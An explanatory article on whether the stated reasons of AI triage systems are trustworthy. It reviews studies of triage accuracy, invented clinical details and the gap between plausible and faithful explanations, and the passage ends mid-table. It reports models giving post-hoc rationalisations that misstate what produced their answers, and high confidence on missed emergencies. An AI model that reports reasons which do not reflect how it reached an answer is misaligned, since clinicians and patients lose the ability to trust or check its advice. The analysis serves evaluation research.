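# Can the Reasons Given by Generative AI Triage Systems Be Trusted?

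## What is a generative AI triage system, and how does it produce a reason?

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, advisers do it over the telephone, and people do it for themselves when they decide whether a pain can wait. A generative AI triage system does it with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It takes a description of the patient in ordinary language and replies in ordinary language, usually with a triage level (the urgency category it assigns) and an explanation (the text it gives in support of that level). The explanation often reads like a clinician's notes, but how much a reader can infer from it depends on how the system produced it.

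### Triage scales and triage errors

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI, which the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts the share at 94%. Level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least, and a nurse assigns a level by answering up to four questions in a fixed order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is normally level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of hospital resource the patient will need. Several means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. All blood tests together count as one resource and an X-ray as another, while tablets and crutches don't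 count. The nurse then checks the vital signs and considers moving the patient to a more urgent level if, for instance, an adult's heart rate is above 100.

For example, a patient with chest pain is level 2 under the handbook if the pain might come from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the patient doesn't need immediate lifesaving treatment.

The ESI is designed for patients who have already come to the hospital. Someone at home must first decide whether to go. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used four levels for consumer chatbots: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and go to the emergency department. Other researchers have used this scale or a close variant. Its top level covers everyone who belongs in an emergency department,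 a group that the ESI splits into five levels, so a system's accuracy on one scale is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other.

Under-triage means assigning a less urgent level than the reference standard, which is the level the evaluators treat as correct. Over-triage means assigning a more urgent one. Under-triage can leave a person with a heart attack in a waiting room or at home. Over-triage diverts staff and beds to people who could have waited, and *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* links the resulting crowding to worse outcomes. Trauma systems tolerate more over-triage than under-triage. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual goals as no more than 5% under-triage and no more than 35% over-triage. A system can meet the 5% goal by sending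 everyone to hospital, so both rates are needed to judge it.

### Who uses these systems in late 2026

The public already asks AI chat systems millions of health questions each day, according to *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026). On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature meant partly to advise people how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that no clinician reviews that advice before the person reads it.

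The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its locations. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds in the pilot. Such an agent affects which callers reach a nurse directly, even if it never states a triage level.

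Emergency departments seem to be more cautious with chatbots. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they are starting to test chatbots to order the patient queue. Much of the published evidence comes from researchers who ran old patient records through a model.

Hospitals also have another kind of AI for triage, scoring software, which is easily confused with generative systems. It takes inputs such as age, vital signs and the main complaint, and returns a number, such as the probability that the patient will need intensive care. This basic output doesn't include a reason. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed studies going back to 2010 and reported a pooled area under the curve of 0.874 across four studies of adult emergency patients. That is good discrimination.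 Given one patient who became critically ill and one who didn't, the software scores the first higher about 87 times in 100. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, compared the two kinds of AI on 14,832 visits to a Korean children's emergency department. The scoring model worked from structured data, while the language model received each visit as text, including what the nurse had written.

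The phrase "AI triage" covers both. In *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Cheng (2026) summarises a study in which nurses with an AI decision-support tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately. That result for one tool is not evidence about the prose another tool writes.

### How accurate the levels are

The largest test on real patients comes from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the records of 39,375 emergency patients and compared the models' ESI levels with those that physicians had assigned at the time. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. An error of three levels counts nine times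 as much as an error of one level. DeepSeek v3.1 did best, with a kappa of 0.467 and an exact match in 59.4% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.402 and 48.0%, and the quick "Instant" version of GPT-5 only 0.176 and 40.1%. On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had.

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a German study of 16,107 adult walk-in visits, found a wider range of kappas, from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a structured, stepwise prompt reached the top of that range. Repeat runs produced substantially different output in 23% of cases, which is a problem for a tool meant to rank patients.

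Both studies treat the staff's level as the right answer, so a model that agreed perfectly with the staff would reproduce their mistakes. These are fairly common. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses applying the ESI were 59% accurate. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 5.3 million American emergency visits received the wrong level.

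Newer models do better, though on easier tasks. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes (short patient cases for testing) and tested six chatbots on them in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The chatbots chose the correct triage level, out of three, 89.1% of the time. Half the vignettes were emergencies, so always choosing the emergency department would have scored 50%. Even so, 12.3% of responses contained a medical error. On respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 77.3% exact matches and 4.7% under-triage for ChatGPT-5.5.

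Chatbots were similarly cautious in emergency psychiatric triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that they under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), and that 97.1% of all their errors overstated the urgency.

How a person asks a system for triage greatly affects its accuracy. In tests by Linzmayer and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the correct level out of four in 85.3% of clear cases when it had to pick a label, the best result among 12 models. In free conversation, its accuracy fell to 71.9%, and under-triage rose from 7.1% to 25.6%. In emergencies, replies often opened with soft advice, such as calling the doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down. Consumers mostly use these systems in conversation, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to them.

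We can learn little from this about the reasons these systems give. In the Greek study, for example, the prompt required a triage level, a clinic and an admission prediction, but no explanation. A system can choose the right level for bad reasons, and it can also give an excellent-sounding explanation for the wrong level.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far ends with "ESI level:" and the model gives "2" a probability of 70% and "3" a probability of 25%. If the software picks at random according to those probabilities, the same patient will get level 2 on most runs and level 3 on about a quarter. This random choice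 is one source of the variation between repeat runs that Benning and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both saw.

The model performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce a token from the patient's details, and none of them appear in the text. It generates the explanation by the same procedure as the rest of its output, and that procedure doesn't require it to use any record of how it arrived at the triage level. Because it learned to write explanations largely from text that people wrote, it can produce the sort of reason a person would give for level 2, whether or not that reason affected its choice of level.

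The procedure always uses earlier text as input for later text, so the order of the triage level and the reason matters. Designers have arranged them in several ways.

### Four arrangements of level and reason

In the simplest arrangement the level comes first. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their chatbots to return a triage label, a rationale, a risk summary, a next step and a confidence rating, and listed the items in that order. If a chatbot fills them in as listed, with no working beforehand, the label is already on the page when the rationale begins. Writing *c* for the patient's case, *L* for the level and *R* for the reason, the probability of the whole answer splits into two factors:

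p(L, R | c) = p(L | c) × p(R | c, L)

The vertical bar means "given". The level depends only on the case, while the reason depends on both the case and the level, so the written reason cannot have produced the level. The reason might still correctly describe what produced it. A nurse who glances at a grey, sweating man and calls out "level 2" can afterwards give a true account of what she noticed. But the reason could also be a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification composed for an answer that the model reached on other grounds. The psychiatric study gives cause for caution about text of this kind, since 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings on all 23 missed emergencies.

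Putting the reason first looks like the obvious repair. The model writes out its reasoning step by step, a text known as a chain of thought, and only then gives the level:

p(R, L | c) = p(R | c) × p(L | c, R)

When the model writes the reason first, the level can depend on the reason but doesn't have to. The patient's details are still in the input, and the model may base the level directly on them, or on a single phrase in them. It may then give the same level after a different reason, or after none. In the formula, p(L | c, R) may barely change when R does.

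The model's internal computation may also favour a triage level before the model writes the first word of its reason, and this may slant the reason towards that level. The reason and the level will then agree because they have a common source, even though neither caused the other.

It is also possible that the written reason determines the level but leaves out whatever shaped the reason. For example, an irrelevant remark in the notes could lead the model to describe the symptoms in alarming terms, and those terms could lead it to assign level 2, without the remark appearing in the reason.

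Stepwise prompting succeeded in the German study, which fits the idea that working through the steps helps a model choose a better triage level. This result doesn't show that any particular sentence in those steps improved the choice.

Many recent models write out their working before giving the user a short explanation, and the product may show that working in full, in summary or not at all. All the doubts about reason-first answers apply to the working. The short explanation adds another, because it can leave out the step that mattered or replace it with something tidier. Writing out hidden working also does not guarantee a better triage level. In the Greek study, the "Thinking" version of GPT-5 had a higher kappa than the Instant version (0.258 against 0.176) but slightly fewer exact matches (39.5% against 40.1%).

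Finally, a separate model can write the explanation. A hospital might keep its existing scoring software and add a language model that turns the patient's details and the assigned triage level into a paragraph. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses this design in general terms, with one component making the decision and a generator trained on example explanations writing the text. Such a generator is built mainly to produce explanations that sound right, and nothing guarantees that they match the decision. The hospital's language model would have no access to how the software calculated the level unless someone built a way to pass that information on.

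Designers sometimes describe a system as inherently open to inspection, and a reason-first system could easily be described this way. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against accepting such descriptions without checking them. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

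### Five properties of an explanation

People mean different things when they call an explanation good, and an invented case helps to separate these meanings. The patient is a 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes. For 40 minutes he has felt pressure in the middle of his chest that spreads to his left arm, and he is sweating. His heart rate is 92 and his oxygen saturation is 97%. The triage note also records that his wife, who is a nurse, told him to come in. The system assigns ESI level 2 and writes: "Chest pressure spreading to the left arm, with sweating, in a man with diabetes could be acute coronary syndrome. He needs an ECG within ten minutes."

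| Property | What it requires | How the chest-pain explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Medically correct | The clinical claims are true | "Pain that spreads to the arm points to a strained muscle" |
| Grounded | It contains no clinical facts that are absent from the patient's information | "Given his previous heart attack..." |
| Coherent | It supports the level that the system actually gave | The same text, attached to level 4 |
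| Plausible | It convinces a reader, whatever produced the answer | "Level 2, because his wife is a nurse" |
| Faithful | It correctly reports the factors that produced the answer | The original text, if those symptoms did not produce the level |

The original explanation has the first four properties. It is medically sound, every fact in it is in the note, it supports the triage level given, and most emergency nurses would accept it.

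Suppose someone experiments with the note. They delete the sentence about the wife, and the system returns level 3. They put it back and delete the arm pain, the sweating and the diabetes instead, and the level stays at 2. In this made-up case, the wife's remark, not the symptoms cited in the explanation, determined the level. The explanation is therefore unfaithful, although no one could tell by reading it. This patient is not harmed, because level 2 was correct. But the next man, who has identical symptoms and lives alone, gets level 3. The staff have no reason to expect this, because the explanations they have read sensibly cite arm pain and sweating.

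The implausible reason in the table, "Level 2, because his wife is a nurse", would have been the faithful one here. A clinician would have rejected it immediately and learned something important about the system.

Jacovi and Goldberg drew the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations that most later work relies on. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Some medical papers use "faithful" for what the table calls grounded, which causes confusion. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting, and the same concern could apply to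 triage.

People's ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer, because the raters do not know how it did so. High scores from a panel of physicians show that the explanations are plausible, and probably that they are medically correct.

Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights would not show how the system reached those answers.

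Evidence that an explanation is faithful has to come from some check against the model's behaviour, and these checks rest on assumptions. One check, used in the experiment on the invented note, is to erase the words that an explanation picks out and see whether the decision changes. This assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently. Real symptoms often interact. Sweating, for example, means more alongside chest pressure than alone. Researchers have mostly used such checks to show that a method is unfaithful, because one counterexample is enough for that, while proving faithfulness would require checking an enormous number of inputs.

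Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation is always shorter than the computation behind it and so always loses something. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which kinds of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the idea that faithfulness comes in degrees. In triage, a system's reasons could be a fair guide to its workings for suspected strokes but a poor one for chest pain.

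## Are the stated reasons medically correct and true to the patient's account?

Medical correctness and faithfulness to the patient's account should be the easiest properties of an explanation to check, because a grader can judge them from the patient's information and some medical knowledge, without seeing how the model works. Yet estimates of how often AI health answers contain invented facts range from under 1% to 69%. Much of that variation probably comes from differences in what graders count as invented.

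### Where the 69% figure comes from

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) tests whether triage explanations stick to what the patient said. It uses 39 clinical scenarios from the ChatGPT Health study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, each in two versions, for a total of 78 vignettes. One version gives only the symptoms and history, and the other adds vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results.

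For every vignette, four small open models that run on widely available hardware each generated an explanation of up to 150 words, a triage level and a confidence score. For ChatGPT Health, the researchers reused answers that Ramaswamy and colleagues had collected on 9–11 January 2026, when the underlying model was GPT-5 mini in thinking mode, according to the study log. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged all 390 explanations, answering yes or no to whether the reasoning supported the triage level and whether it introduced any clinical detail missing from the patient's message. Marimuthu and colleagues call the absence of such added details "faithfulness", but the second question measures grounding.

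| Model | Correct level | Grounded | Coherent | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 84.6% | 30.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.5% | 43.6% | 35.9% | 12.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1% | 42.3% | 52.6% | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 33.3% | 41.0% | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.0% | 55.1% | 34.6% | 43.6% | 6.4% |

ChatGPT Health chose the right triage level most often but had the lowest share of grounded explanations. Marimuthu and colleagues report that the judge found at least one fabricated detail in 54 of ChatGPT Health's 78 explanations (69.2%). The accuracy figures are slightly high because 34 of the vignettes had two acceptable levels.

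Marimuthu and colleagues describe accuracy and grounding as moving in opposite directions across the models. The top and bottom rows fit this pattern, but Mistral came second to last on both measures. The standard errors on the grounding figures are between five and six percentage points, so the data don't clearly distinguish ChatGPT Health from Mistral.

### Two examples of fabrication

The paper opens with two explanations that the judge flagged. In one vignette, a 29-year-old man says that he had routine blood tests but doesn't give the results. He feels fine, had a bad cold two weeks ago, and has no bleeding or unusual bruising. Mistral 7B told him that the "elevated INR" in his bloodwork might point to a problem with his liver or his medication. The model had made up this result for INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots.

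That answer is hard to defend, though the prompt invited it. According to the key in *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards* (2026), a supplement to the ChatGPT Health study, this was the version without laboratory data. The full version of the scenario concerns a low platelet count. When Ramaswamy and colleagues removed the results, they kept the prompt's opening line, in which the patient asks what "these results" might mean. The prompt also limited the model to the information in the message, and a good answer would have pointed out that the results were missing.

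The other example is weaker. A 29-year-old man is caring for a six-week-old baby and has been crying, feeling overwhelmed and having frightening thoughts of suicide. Mistral suggested postpartum depression or anxiety, and listed hormonal changes, stress, lack of sleep and the demands of a newborn as possible triggers. Marimuthu and colleagues call this a "biologically impossible diagnosis". But new fathers can become depressed after a birth, and although the mention of hormones is questionable, the other three triggers plainly fit this man. Mistral's suggestion also matches the diagnosis intended by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who wrote the case and list it as a postpartum mood disorder with suicidal ideation. The patient is probably a man because they varied race and gender across copies of each vignette, with a white man as the reference version.

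Marimuthu and colleagues offer these two catches as evidence that the judge is reliable, but they report no comparison with clinicians' verdicts, and they acknowledge that a single model can't reliably catch every fabrication. Both examples come from Mistral. The paper includes no flagged explanation from ChatGPT Health, so a reader can't tell what kinds of details make up the 69.2%.

### How much of the 69% is fabrication?

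The judge's rule treats an explanation as fabricated if it includes any symptom, diagnosis, test result, medication, vital sign or piece of medical history that the patient didn't mention. Under that rule, a doctor's ordinary reasoning counts as fabrication. In the previous section, the explanation for the man with chest pressure said that his symptoms "could be acute coronary syndrome". He never used those words, so a judge that applied the rule literally would fail the explanation. But an explanation of urgency usually has to name the danger, and patients often don't know what it is. Marimuthu and colleagues call the check intentionally strict and acknowledge that it can flag clinical inferences and warnings about how symptoms may develop.

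The laboratory data raise a more serious doubt. Adding clinical data improved ChatGPT Health's accuracy by 15.4 percentage points, but the judge passed only 10.3% of its explanations as grounded, down from 51.3%. The pass rate fell for all five models, by between 38.5 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 61.5 points (Mistral). The published percentages imply that only one of Mistral's 39 explanations passed when the vignettes included clinical data.

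One possible cause is that the judge did not see all the clinical data. The full version of a chest-pain vignette, for instance, reports a normal result for troponin, a blood test for heart damage. If the judge received only the symptoms and history, the sentence "your troponin is normal" would look like an invention, although it is true and relevant. Marimuthu and colleagues say that the judge compared each explanation with "the original patient message", but they do not specify whether that text included the vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results.

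The evidence is mixed on whether the judge was given the clinical data. Ramaswamy and colleagues put the data inside the patient's message, so an unedited copy would have contained them. The new father's message, as printed in the paper, ends with "All labs normal", but it has none of the vital signs or examination findings that the full versions of similar psychiatric vignettes include. A near-total failure rate is about what one would expect from a judge that wasn't given the data.

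Marimuthu and colleagues' explanation is that the models elaborated on the data instead of basing their reasoning on it. That could also be right, since a list of results gives a model more to interpret and the strict rule penalises interpretation. An eight-billion-parameter judge may also be bad at matching a sentence to a table of numbers.

The symptoms-only vignettes avoid this problem because they contained no clinical data for the judge to miss. On these vignettes, the judge flagged 19 of ChatGPT Health's 39 explanations (48.7%). This figure is better to quote than 69.2%, but it still includes legitimate inferences and comes from prompts that asked about missing results. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health made up facts about a patient.

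Length matters too. The researchers ran the four open models again with a prompt that limited the reasoning to two or three sentences, and Gemma 2's grounding rose from 43.6% to 74.4% while its accuracy slipped by 3.9 points. They conclude that shorter reasoning reduces fabrication. But the judge fails a whole explanation for a single new detail, so a longer text has more chances to fail. Suppose that each sentence has a probability *q* of adding a flagged detail, independently of the others. An explanation of *n* sentences then passes with probability

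(1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 10%, an eight-sentence explanation passes 43% of the time and a three-sentence one 73%, which almost exactly matches Gemma's two scores. Eight sentences is a guess at what fits into 150 words, but the calculation shows that the whole improvement could have come from writing less, with each sentence as unreliable as before.

Patients may still be better off with the short version, because they would read fewer invented facts. But under the limit, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

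### Physicians who found almost nothing

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* by asking physicians. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions sampled from r/AskDocs, an online forum where the public asks for medical advice. Five licensed physicians rated the 90 answers, seeing each original post next to its three answers in random order and without the models' names.

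Each physician could flag an answer for hallucinated facts. They did so once in 450 readings, for a Claude answer, which gives rates of 0.7% for Claude and zero for the other two.

The physicians rated the medical content of the answers lower than their faithfulness to the patient's account. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT scored 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. For the appropriateness of the urgency, the scores were 3.97, 3.50 and 3.43. An answer can evidently stay within the patient's account and still be wrong or incomplete.

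Ten laypeople rated the same answers and hardly distinguished between the models. Their average trustworthiness scores ranged from 3.83 to 3.98, in the same order as the physicians' accuracy scores but much closer together. For ChatGPT's answers, lay trust had a correlation of 0.50 with the physicians' ratings of logical consistency and 0.03 with their ratings of medical accuracy. That would fit readers who trust an answer because its reasoning seems coherent. For Gemini, however, lay trust had a correlation of 0.47 with accuracy. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 such correlations, each from 30 questions, so a few may be due to chance.

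The hallucination result also rests on a small sample, because the 150 readings per model cover only 30 answers, each read five times. Finding no invented facts in 30 answers is compatible with a true hallucination rate of nearly 10%.

### Why the two results are so far apart

The studies set different tasks and tested different models. Afolabi and colleagues asked the models to reply concisely to a forum post and leave out unnecessary details. They didn't ask for a triage level or a justification of one. Marimuthu and colleagues asked for an explanation of up to 150 words, often with a set of laboratory results to discuss. The physicians assessed answers from three companies' leading models of 2025, while the Llama judge assessed the output of GPT-5 mini and of models with seven to nine billion parameters.

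The physicians and the Llama judge also used different definitions of hallucination. A physician looking for "hallucinated facts" will probably not object to a sensible suggestion about what might be wrong, but the Llama judge had instructions to object to any new clinical detail. The physicians may have erred in the other direction and flagged too little. Each made 630 judgements, seven on each of 90 answers, and could easily have missed a small invention, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned.

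The definition of invention and the format probably affect the score more than the choice of model. In the study by Marimuthu and colleagues, adding clinical data lowered ChatGPT Health's score by 41 points, and shortening the explanation raised Gemma's by 31, without any change to either model. A measure that varies this much can't support a comparison between two studies that differ in nearly every respect. The real rate of invention in triage explanations is probably well above 1% for small models and well below 69% for ChatGPT Health, but these studies don't allow a narrower estimate. Two physicians could resolve much of the doubt by rereading the 54 flagged ChatGPT Health explanations alongside the full vignettes.

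### What urologists thought of the reasons

Unlike these two studies, Cai and colleagues' August 2026 test of six chatbots on urological emergencies had clinicians grade the reason for a triage level. Two urologists with more than ten years' experience rated 900 responses in random order on eight items, using a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One item was whether the response accurately explained why the patient did or didn't need the emergency department immediately. Another was whether it recommended the right time and place to get care.

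| Chatbot | Explanation of urgency | Timing and place of care |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Afu | 4.08 | 4.52 |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 3.77 | 4.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 3.68 | 4.61 |
| Kimi 3.0 | 3.56 | 4.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.55 | 4.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.53 | 4.48 |

Every chatbot scored higher for its advice than for the reason behind it, usually by close to a full point. The prompt may explain some of this gap, because the researchers pasted in each vignette without instructions and so never asked for reasons. The rating scale doesn't distinguish a wrong reason from a thin or missing one, so a score of 3 could mean any of these.

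Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, gave the best explanations but scored lowest on putting the important information first (3.49, against 4.56 or more for the others). A fuller explanation can make the instruction to go to hospital harder to find. Ant Afu's replies also used terms such as "percutaneous nephrostomy", which a patient is unlikely to know.

The urologists also graded errors, finding minor ones in 27 responses, major ones in 56 and dangerous ones in 28. In one case that worried them, a 58-year-old man with diabetes had a low fever, and numbness and swelling between the genitals and the anus. This could be early Fournier gangrene, a fast-moving infection that destroys tissue and requires urgent surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to nerve damage from diabetes. It recommended a routine appointment "today or tomorrow", and the emergency department only if his temperature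 passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or he developed substantial pain.

This reasoning starts from a fact in the vignette, and diabetes does damage nerves, but the reasoning is still dangerous in this patient. A strict grounding rule would flag the nerve damage because he never mentioned it. It would also flag "this could be Fournier gangrene", the inference the urologists wanted to see. So the rule can't be used to distinguish the best explanation of this case from one of the worst.

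The advice that accompanies a correct triage level can also be unsafe. In a case of paraphimosis, where a retracted foreskin gets stuck and can cut off the blood supply, Kimi and DeepSeek rightly sent the patient to the emergency department. They also gave him detailed instructions for fixing it by hand, which both urologists judged unsafe because failed attempts could delay treatment.

The two urologists agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.965 for a single rater's overall quality score (1 is perfect agreement). In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the figure was 0.49 for the average of all five physicians, which implies only about 0.16 for one physician. The difference isn't so surprising, because Cai and colleagues used two specialists from one field and ten types of emergency, while the five physicians came from specialties including general practice, dermatology,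 radiology and anaesthetics, and judged whatever the public had asked. High agreement shows that the two urologists applied the same standard, but other urologists, or emergency nurses, might apply a different one. Cai and colleagues report agreement for the average of the eight items, not separately for the explanation of urgency.

### How to grade the reasons

A sound protocol would give graders exactly the text the model received, including laboratory results. They would then grade each claim in an explanation separately, so that a long explanation doesn't fail merely for being long.

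Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, checked whether AI-written conversations were true to patient records. They had GPT-4.1 turn the records into conversations between a nurse and a patient, which GPT-5.2 then used for triage. In 50 of the conversations, they sorted each piece of clinical information by whether it was directly in the record, rephrased from the record, or new. About 36% was directly in the record, 64% was rephrased, and none was new. Two emergency nurses also rated the conversations for realism. None of this work assessed GPT-5.2's reasons, although Albalawi and colleagues propose showing such reasons to triage nurses on a dashboard.

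Explanations need one more distinction, because an inference can be sensible or foolish. For the man with chest pressure, a rule that permits inference would sort the claims like this:

| Claim | Strict rule | Rule that permits inference |
|---|---|---|
| "You are sweating" | Grounded | In the patient's note |
| "This could be acute coronary syndrome" | Fabricated | Reasonable inference |
| "Pain that spreads to the arm points to a strained muscle" | Fabricated | Inference from a real symptom, but medically wrong |
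| "Given your previous heart attack" | Fabricated | Invented |

The researchers should write the rule before anyone starts grading, with worked examples for borderline cases. A workable rule might allow a possible diagnosis, or a warning about what could happen next, if a clinician could infer it from the stated facts. It would never allow a test result, medication or past illness that isn't in the patient's information.

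The graders should be clinicians who do triage, and they shouldn't know which model wrote which explanation. It would also help to hide the triage level while they check the facts, because a grader who sees that the system got the level right may forgive a poor reason for it.

At least two clinicians should grade each explanation independently. Researchers should measure their agreement before the graders discuss their answers, and report it separately for grounding and medical correctness. Raw percentage agreement is misleading when invented details are rare. If two graders each flag a random 1% of explanations, they will agree on about 98% of them without having detected anything. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about zero.

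Clinicians can't read hundreds of thousands of explanations, so large studies will need an AI judge. Marimuthu and colleagues plan to try stronger judges and a panel of several models. Before relying on either, researchers could test each one on explanations that clinicians have already graded, and publish how many invented details it misses and how many sound inferences it wrongly flags.

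## Does the explanation agree with the level of urgency it accompanies?

An explanation can be medically correct and true to the patient's account but still support a different triage level from the one it accompanies. Marimuthu and colleagues used an AI judge, which found this mismatch in nearly half of ChatGPT Health's answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who ran the original test of ChatGPT Health, published some of the explanations that came with its most serious errors. These are more informative than the judge's yes-or-no score, which doesn't show what a mismatch looks like or whether a patient could spot it.

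### The ChatGPT Health test

The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, used 30 clinical scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, with and without clinical data. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing four details that had two settings each: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something like a lack of insurance or transport made it hard to get care. ChatGPT Health answered the resulting 960 prompts, each in a new conversation.

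Three physicians independently chose the correct urgency level for each vignette, using the guidelines of 56 medical societies. They agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.90). They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases.

Every prompt required the same three items in the same order: an explanation of up to 150 words, a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and a confidence score. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even when it would normally have asked a question first. The explanation came before the letter, but the model may already have chosen the letter in its hidden reasoning.

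On the vignettes with one correct urgency level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It was right 93.0% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, and 76.9% of the time when the visit should be within 24 to 48 hours. Accuracy was 48.4% for emergencies and 35.2% for patients who could stay at home, because it usually told those patients to see a doctor.

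### Two scenarios behind the headline

That last figure made the news. Healthcare Brew (2026), for example, reported that ChatGPT Health didn't send patients to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that needed it. The percentage comes from 33 of 64 answers (51.6%), and all 64 concern just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. In all 33 answers, ChatGPT Health chose C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

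| Emergency | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Under-triaged, with clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

In the peer review that accompanies the paper, a reviewer doubted that so few emergency vignettes could support its main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by adding the four textbook emergencies in the bottom row. They tested these on 27 January, possibly on a newer build of the model, and ChatGPT Health sent all 128 patients to the emergency department.

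Counting all six emergencies would lower under-triage to 17% (33 of 192). That figure is no more meaningful than 51.6%, since a researcher could move it either way by adding more strokes or more asthma attacks. The reviewer also pointed out that changing the patient's race, gender and circumstances had barely affected the answers, so the 960 prompts were not 960 separate tests. In these data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency almost every time and another occasionally.

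Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will develop. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told OPB that the difficult cases were those with an "element of time" (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). This explanation is plausible, but two scenarios aren't enough to establish it.

### The asthma explanations

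The asthma patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours, and has had only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. The supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues quotes from five of ChatGPT Health's explanations, all of which came with an urgency level of C. One states that the patient can speak in full sentences and isn't using accessory muscles, the extra neck and chest muscles that people use when they struggle to breathe, "so it doesn't appear immediately life-threatening, but you should be evaluated promptly."

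| Sign or measurement | What the five passages do with it |
|---|---|
| Speaks in full sentences | All five cite it as a good sign |
| No use of accessory muscles | All five cite it as a good sign |
| Only partial relief from four inhaler uses | One mentions that the attack has persisted despite the inhaler |
| Peak flow 320 L/min, against a personal best of 520 | None mentions it |
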